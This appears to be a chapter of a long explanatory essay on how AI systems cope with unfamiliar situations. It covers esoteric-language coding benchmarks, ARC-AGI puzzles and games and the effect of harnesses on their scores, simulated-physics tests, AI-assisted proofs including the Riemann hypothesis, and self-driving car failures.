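The EsoLang-Bench website reported early on that programming agents with an interpreter did about twice as well as models that only received prompts. OpenAI's agent Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck. By June the results were very different. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents a folder in which they could edit files and run programs without limit. Each agent worked through the 80 tasks in order, with up to three submissions per task, and could reuse what it had written for earlier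 ones. The researchers left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow.

The table compares each model's best result from prompting, including the rounds of feedback, with its result in the workspace.

| Language | GPT-5.4, prompting | GPT-5.4, workspace | Kimi K2.5, prompting | Kimi K2.5, workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
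| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% over the four languages in the workspace. On SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairs to real software, the same six agents all scored between 73% and 80%. The tests in obscure languages therefore showed differences between the agents that a familiar test had not.

The strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand, a technique called metaprogramming that the prompt did not suggest. To add two numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters, which passed. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse working arithmetic code, instead of tracking every cell through thousands of symbols.

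When Sharma and colleagues banned this technique, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck tasks instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Both still solved several times more than the five GPT-5.4 solved from prompting, so running and correcting code freely helped even without generated programs.

Written advice about the technique did not help weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck tasks with or without the advice, but 64 when the researchers also supplied a small library of working Python parts. The library raised GPT-5.4 mini's total from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 4 to 7. Sonnet could use the technique but evidently could not build the parts for it.

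Most of GPT-5.4's original drop was therefore a reasoning gap. It could solve the tasks in Python and had the rules of the new language, but from prompts alone it could not keep exact track of a long, awkward program. Whitespace is a less certain case, because GPT-5.4 had never produced a valid program in it. By running code, it may have learned things about the language that it had not picked up from the documentation, which would make part of the failure a coverage gap.

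Breadth helped indirectly. GPT-5.4 needed little experience of Brainfuck because it had so much experience of Python, and it found a way to turn the unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is nearly a counterexample to the reliability premise, but Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were absent from training, and they cannot inspect the closed models' training data. The technique also depends on an exact way to check results, such as an interpreter, which an agent learning an undocumented office procedure would not have.

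### Easy questions, every time

By late 2026 the leading models made few mistakes on easy questions, so researchers began to ask how consistently the models answered them correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word is on a neon sign.

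The questions come in families of one original and three close variants. Each original had to be simple and relatable, and a failure by a leading model had to seem absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get the original wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam is therefore a collection of known weak spots, and models would make errors less often on easy questions in general.

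Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best model scored 92.4% on this strict measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of 12 representative models scored 18.6% on the strict measure, although it too nearly always succeeded at least once.

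The fall from 97% to 86% need not reflect a separate weakness. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The strict score shows how much a small error rate matters to someone who needs every answer to be right.

The 100% score suggests that the best models have the ability each question requires and that most of their failures come from not using it consistently. But the score requires only one success in several tries, so a model that cannot count mugs properly may still guess the correct answer, 4.

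This matters most for questions about pictures, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with picture questions than with text and symbols. One plausible reason is that a model that misreads a picture at the start cannot recover the lost detail by reasoning. Another benchmark from the same month, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses. Its 2,876 visual questions cover tasks from reading text to tracking objects and are designed so that ordinary people can answer them reliably from the picture alone.

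The exam also gives some idea of how newer models would do on the older tests. Like the base 9 and swapped chess piece tests, two of its categories involve following a rule that ignores what the symbols mean, or suppressing the answer a model would naturally give. The best models made few mistakes, mostly on questions with pictures, so they probably got nearly all of these right on a single try. GPT-4's large drops in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do.

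The remaining errors pose a different problem for the reliability premise. It links unreliability to distance from the training data, but mugs, signs and simple counting are very familiar subjects. If models still make mistakes on them, a familiar input doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and users can't avoid errors just by keeping to ordinary tasks. A model that reads 1,000 photographed receipts a day with 97% accuracy will get about 30 wrong, and those 30 may look as ordinary as the rest.

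## Tests built on rules the model must discover

Models usually had the rules of the altered problems, because the prompt stated them or the problem was familiar. In other tests, a model has to work out the rules from examples or by experiment. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours, which a language model can receive as numbers. Here is a miniature puzzle in the same style, with 0 for an empty square:

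```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
3 0 0     0 0 0     0 2 0     0 0 0     0 5 0
0 0 6  →  0 0 0     0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 8 0  →  ?
0 0 0     3 0 6     4 0 0     4 2 0     0 0 1
```

In both examples, the coloured squares fall to the bottom. The test grid has two coloured squares above an empty one in the same column, an arrangement that neither example shows. Someone who thinks of the squares as solid objects will leave the 5 on top of the 8, so the middle row becomes 0 5 0 and the bottom row 0 8 1. The puzzles are meant to require only this kind of basic knowledge about objects and shapes, not language or facts about the world.

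Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing published solutions helps little with hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps. People average about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds on one from the second. According to the guide *Navigating ARC-AGI*, ARC-AGI-2 has about 1,000 public training puzzles and three test sets of 120 puzzles each, one of which is public. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses a second, "semi-private" set to test companies' models over the internet, with a small risk that puzzles leak. It keeps the third for a competition in which programs run without internet access.

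Broad pretraining alone did not solve these puzzles. The foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that language models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose only when reasoning models arrived, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

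### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, press an undo button or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers used no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge would not help.

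The foundation made 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, but the typical person does not solve them all.

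The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / model actions)².

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If they needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, it scores 1%. A level can score at most 115%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people scores

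(1 + 2 + 3)/15 × (1/2)² = 10%.

So a low score can hide some progress. But the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.5%. A model would have scored nearly 7% by finishing just the first level of every game as efficiently as people do.

### From under 1% to almost 100%

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the GPT-5.6 models had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

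OpenAI's researchers were puzzled because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a commercial video game. They examined its attempts and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the foundation's harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part.

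OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced old material with a summary, a technique called *compaction*. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. The 38.3% should be compared with the 13.3%, not with the 7.8%, which comes from the harder semi-private games. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

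Chollet did not object to the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but are acceptable if everyone clearly reports settings and costs. The headline's comparison also has a problem, because OpenAI's 38.3% was for the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 appears in the same ARC Prize list as Sol's semi-private score of 7.8%.

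In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. On the semi-private games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Many reports, including one by the news site TNW, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out, so the comparable rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

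With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. ARC Prize found that once the best models have worked out how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Before launch, it had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

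The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for as long as its budget allows before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra recorded what it learned in its own shorthand. In a game with extendable mechanisms in different colours, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for two steps of a plan, where 8 and 10 are colours. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze. When later levels added guards and moving patrols, it wrote more programs to handle them, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

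The foundation published its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a large gap between the harnesses for other models too.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | probably 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

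The 97.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's list. ARC Prize does not name the harness there, but the list's scores for the other three models match their adapter scores.

The same list shows that skill with the grid puzzles does not guarantee skill with the games. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the games. Part of that difference may come from the harness. Another likely reason is that a puzzle supplies all the evidence at once, while a game player has to decide what to try and remember what happened.

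### What a model loses between moves

The gap between the two harnesses points to memory as a third possible cause of failure in new situations, besides training coverage and reasoning. A model may discover the right rule and then lose it. Training coverage cannot explain the gap because the model's weights are the same in both harnesses. The failure also doesn't show that the model reasons badly, because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions no longer has all the information it needs.

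The loss also wastes tokens, because the model has to work out the same things again. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. More thinking before each move did not make up for what was lost between moves. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% with the standard harness and reasoning set to the maximum.

That result also makes the explanation less certain. If "none" switches off nearly all hidden reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from a better record of the game. The published scores cannot separate the two effects because the adapter changes how the model keeps both its reasoning and its record of the game.

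The standard harness also tests whether a model can tell what will matter later and write it down, which is useful in any job too long for the model to keep everything in view. Fable 5.2 scored 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with this harness, although Astra scored slightly higher with the adapter. The foundation holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But its human testers kept their ordinary memory between moves, so the adapter is closer to their situation in that respect.

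*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does more than supply memory. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the moves so far, and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the foundation's harness. The higher figure is somewhat generous, because the researchers gave games with a score below 80 a second run at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, a lack of ability cannot explain most of Sol's original failure on these games.

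The people who designed the harness deserve some of the credit for such a score. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A strategy that people have found for some games may not work in the next, whereas letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no hints about any game.

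### How new the rules were

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation itself gave a sceptical explanation for reasoning models' success on its first two tests. It argued that these models can automate a field only if their pretraining covers it well enough and answers can be checked exactly. It concluded that a model's reasoning ability is tied to its knowledge, unlike human reasoning. If so, high scores on the grid puzzles may mean only that the puzzles had become familiar.

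When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours these numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, though this doesn't show that it had seen the hidden test puzzles.

The foundation argued that a company could train a model for the test without seeing the hidden puzzles. The company can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, then train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. With millions of invented puzzles, few kinds of rule in the hidden set would still be new to the model. Competitors have openly used a version of this method. The winner of the 2025 competition trained a small language model on generated puzzles and scored 24%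 on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% for 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed it and that the best scored 91.25%. Their programs ran offline on unpublished puzzles, so they cannot have looked up the answers, but they may have been trained on very similar puzzles.

The same suspicion is weaker for the games, because the foundation deliberately made the private ones unlike the public ones. Companies still had more than five months between the games' release and Astra's test to generate practice games of their own. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI did so. Practice cannot explain Sol's improvement in July, because its weights had not changed. Sol also beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended, according to OpenAI. This is only weak evidence, because it is a single success in the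 sequel to an existing game.

Small systems without broad pretraining can also solve some of these puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. It learned from the training puzzles and from the test puzzles' examples, with the test answers hidden, and solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for the shortest set of operations that explains the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing time each.

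These systems learned nothing from text, so a model can infer some new rules without wide knowledge. This counts against the foundation's claim that reasoning is tied to knowledge, at least for grid puzzles. A moderate score on these puzzles is therefore no evidence that broad pretraining helps. But Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles require, and Case and Danger built pattern detectors for basic concepts into their program, so both systems mainly had to combine familiar parts in new ways. The best frontier models solve far more of ARC-AGI-2, but they combine broad pretraining with reasoning training and possibly a lot of practice on similar puzzles, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these accounts for the difference.

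The foundation does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules under which the same action always has the same result. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Simulated worlds with altered physics

Scientific discovery is harder than the games because measurements contain errors and important causes may be invisible. The benchmark *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on 22 simulated worlds with both difficulties. The particles in each world move according to an unusual law. In some worlds, gravity weakens with distance in an unfamiliar way, and others have invisible particles or an extra dimension.

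In each round, the model places test particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and decides when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions with about 5% random error. The model can also propose a formula and have a program fit its constants to the data. At the end, it must explain the law in words and write a program that predicts how new particles will move. It passes if the prediction error is below 10% of the natural spread of the positions, measured in squared distances, and the explanation earns at least 90% of the marks. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the explanations using a guide written by experts.

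In the "oscillator" world, the force between particles regularly changes direction. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that a fixed object pulls a test particle with an acceleration of 1 for five seconds, then pushes it away just as strongly for five seconds, and so on. A particle that starts at rest will move 12.5 units toward the object in the first five seconds and reach a speed of 5. A model that takes all its measurements in this period will see an ordinary attraction and predict that, after ten seconds, the particle will have moved

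½ × 1 × 10² = 50 units

and reached a speed of 10. In fact, the push slows the particle down, so after ten seconds it has moved 25 units and has stopped. More precise measurements in the first five seconds would not reveal the mistake. The model has to measure later, or release an identical particle at the five-second mark and see it move away. Wiemann and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which a model did not measure at enough different times to notice that the force was changing.

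The two strongest of the eleven models did well in the oscillator world, but most of the others did not. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. The best open model passed 9.1% within five attempts, and four models passed none.

GPT-5.5 predicted positions more accurately than Opus 4.7, with about a fifth of the average squared error, but its explanations were slightly worse. With more than four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a type of law early and then only adjusted the constants. Opus's explanations kept improving up to the maximum of 16 rounds. Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the particles' starting positions were random, while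 the open models did about as well either way.

Even the best models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle, a third species or an extra dimension. The models almost certainly knew these concepts, since textbooks and popular science books discuss dark matter and extra dimensions at length. Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation. The failures therefore look more like gaps in reasoning than gaps in training coverage. One could test this by giving a model data from a well-designed experiment and checking whether it recognizes the hidden cause.

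The worlds are also less new than the games in one respect. Researchers designed them by modifying known physics, so a model can draw on many suitable ideas. This may help explain why Opus 4.7 passed half the worlds in five attempts but scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 that same spring. The physics test also kept a log of every experiment, so the model could fit its formulas to all the earlier data.

*DiscoverPhysics* ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their default reasoning settings, and much stronger models have appeared since. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's scores with the standard harness rose from under 1% with GPT-5.5 to over 60% with GPT-6 Astra. The pass rates in *DiscoverPhysics* may be similarly out of date, but the ARC-AGI-3 games have no hidden causes or measurement errors, so success in them does not guarantee success in the *DiscoverPhysics* worlds.

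### Slipping back into ordinary physics

Familiar ideas can also make new rules harder to discover. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) gave models 10 to 12 descriptions of what happens in an imaginary world, written in everyday language without the terms of modern physics. The model had to infer the rules, restate them precisely, predict the outcomes of new situations, and then review its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, in which the model received only its own earlier answers.

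In one of the three worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), whereas in real physics it equals mass times acceleration (F = ma). An object there moves only while something pushes it. Consider how long a push takes to move a cart a distance *d* from rest:

- with F = mv, the time is m × d / F, so doubling the force halves the time
- with F = ma, the time is √(2 × m × d / F), so doubling the force reduces it by only about 29%.

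Under both laws, a harder push gets the cart there sooner, so a model that reverts to ordinary physics will predict the right direction of change but the wrong amount.

Zhang found this pattern in Decay World, the most complicated world, which has unfamiliar rules in four areas of physics. The models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they returned to standard formulas. None of the 15 runs in Decay World passed, compared with 6 of 15 in the F = mv world and 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics.

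There were too few runs for the exact pass rates to mean much, but the type of error is informative. The models understood the new rules well enough to predict the direction of each change, so their wrong ratios look like a reasoning gap. Broad pretraining probably contributed to this gap, since a model that had never been trained on Newton's laws could not have reverted to them. GPT-4 had similar trouble with addition in base 9, where it also had to set aside a rule it had practised far more often. Broad pretraining gives a model more ideas to try in a new situation, but it also strengthens habits that may be wrong there.

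The models were also poor at detecting their own mistakes. In at least two thirds of the runs that contained an earlier error, the model's review of its own work listed no errors. Zhang's test gave the models no way to check a prediction against the imaginary world. But in a game or simulation, a wrong rule eventually leads to a move or measurement whose result differs from the model's prediction, and a model that still has a record of that prediction can then revise the rule.

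## Systems at work in mathematics, driving and robotics

Unlike the tests described so far, mathematics and driving present AI systems with new situations that nobody chose. A proof of an open problem cannot have been in a model's training data, except in the rare case where someone published a solution that other people overlooked. A self-driving car has to respond within seconds to whatever happens on the street.

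### What AI proved in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest proved or disproved a general statement.

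Twelve days later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that a wave can focus very intensely only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn. Mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture until 2025.

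The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the problem of determining whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With 50 variables, there are about 10^15 possible settings. According to the hypothesis, the time any method needs in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had assumed this in hundreds of papers. A model that only repeated the prevailing view in its training data would have described the hypothesis as true.

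The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains, the hypothesis says that the distribution of prime numbers never strays too far from its expected pattern. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small x the error of that estimate is less than

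√x × ln(x) / (8π).

For x = one trillion, this is about 1.1 million. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only 38,263. People had long been able to check such cases one at a time, but the proof covers all of them.

Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had checked that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

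### How much search and guidance the proofs needed

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results of 6 October, or roughly one result for every eleven problems. Leech and his co-authors estimate that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total per published result was about $1,100 to $11,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such a problem might take. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders know little about how much help the model had with the others.

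A model that solves a tenth of the problems may have solved only the ones that happened to suit it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss this way, because people had named the problem in advance as a test of AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point, and reports that just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.

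Human guidance mattered more here. In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, then guiding Claude to a similar situation for the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks and started from another AI system's result, a method in OpenAI's October release.

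In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) supposes that Alpöge's success came both from skill with AI systems and from access to better models and more computing power, but does not know how much each contributed. Nobody has published a test of the same model on the same problem without Alpöge. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about a mathematician and a model working together than about what the model would have done alone.

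### Known methods or new ideas

Mathematicians have found a lot of recombination of existing ideas in these proofs. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible. Even so, he was stunned by the solutions and called them "deeply creative".

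In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes of the "clever new ideas" in the October papers. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key step in the local smoothing proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. This equation was not already in the literature, but introducing an extra equation to make a problem easier is an old and common strategy in mathematics.

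The Riemann proof shows how hard it can be to separate the two. It descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, in which one counts the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then

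m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D / m.

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. The bound gets tighter as each zero repeats more often.

Repeated zeros are defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivative, so Stepanov's method had no obvious equivalent for the primes. The new proof imitates the repetition with theta lifts, a known way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. In his letter, Alpöge credits Claude with the suggestion that most surprised him, which was to chain together about √X of these lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. When X is one million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both decades old, but using theta lifts to replace the missing part of Stepanov's method, in a chain that long, was new.

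In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador's sorting method was automatic and relied on file names, and he notes that he is not a mathematician. A proof of 17 million lines can also cover more fields than a short one simply because it is longer, so the figures support the impression that the proof is broad but don't prove that its breadth was decisive.

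Zador also recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The chained theta lifts look more like such a connection, and as far as anyone can yet tell, the hypothesis did not need a new type of mathematics.

That judgement may change, because few people understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* provides a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the proof to thirteen statements in classical terms, which it does not itself prove. It also lists the published results that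 the Lean proof uses, and that list is the best starting point for separating the old parts from the new.

### What the proofs refute

If "near the training data" means close to a solved example, the reliability premise implies that these proofs should be either impossible or flukes, but hundreds of results in two months are too many to be flukes. A defender of the argument can reply that every part of each proof was near something in the training data and only the arrangement was new. But combining familiar parts in new ways is compositional generalization, which Fodor and Pylyshyn said a network could not be counted on to achieve. A defender who accepts that networks can do this gives up most of what made the argument worrying.

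The proofs do not show that the model is reliable by itself. It published nothing on about ten of every eleven problems, and OpenAI had to withdraw three of the October papers and repair 14 others within days. Even if a model wrote each line correctly 99.99% of the time, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 1,700 wrong ones. Lean finds such lines, and the model can then rewrite them.

In the theory of Uzunoglu and colleagues, a model's discoveries come with falsehoods. A checker also removes these falsehoods when the model's plausible candidates come with proofs, because checking them in Lean shows which are right. A model combined with Lean therefore produces either a valid proof or nothing, so people can rely on the combination even when the model alone is usually wrong.

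### Why rare events matter on the road

A self-driving car has no such checker. It can't try a maneuver and undo it if it is a mistake, so a single failure may kill someone. Dangerous situations are also rare by nature.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving it would take to show that a fleet is at least as safe as people. If people cause r deaths per mile, a fleet with the same death rate has a probability of about

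e^(−r × n)

of driving n miles without a death. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles at the time, so a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Any particular kind of fatal accident is much rarer than fatal accidents in general, so even a very large fleet may meet it for the first time when passengers are on board.

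On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In its recall announcement of February 2024, Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup was not facing the way it was moving. The software could recognise pickups and tow trucks, but this arrangement of them was new. The second collision also shows that cars in a fleet tend to make the same mistake because they all run the same software, whereas two human drivers would probably not both have misjudged the pickup.

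A worse case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as it was designed to do after many kinds of crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. In recall documents filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise estimated that without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 to 100 million miles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis.

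Pulling over is normally sensible, but it was harmful here because the driving system didn't account for a person under the car, much as a standard formula became wrong in Zhang's imaginary worlds.

Some failures involve common things. In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that, 19 times since the start of the school year, Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses with their stop signals on. According to the district, five of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars. School buses are common on American roads, so it is hard to blame a lack of examples without knowing how the buses, lanes and signals were arranged each time.

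### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

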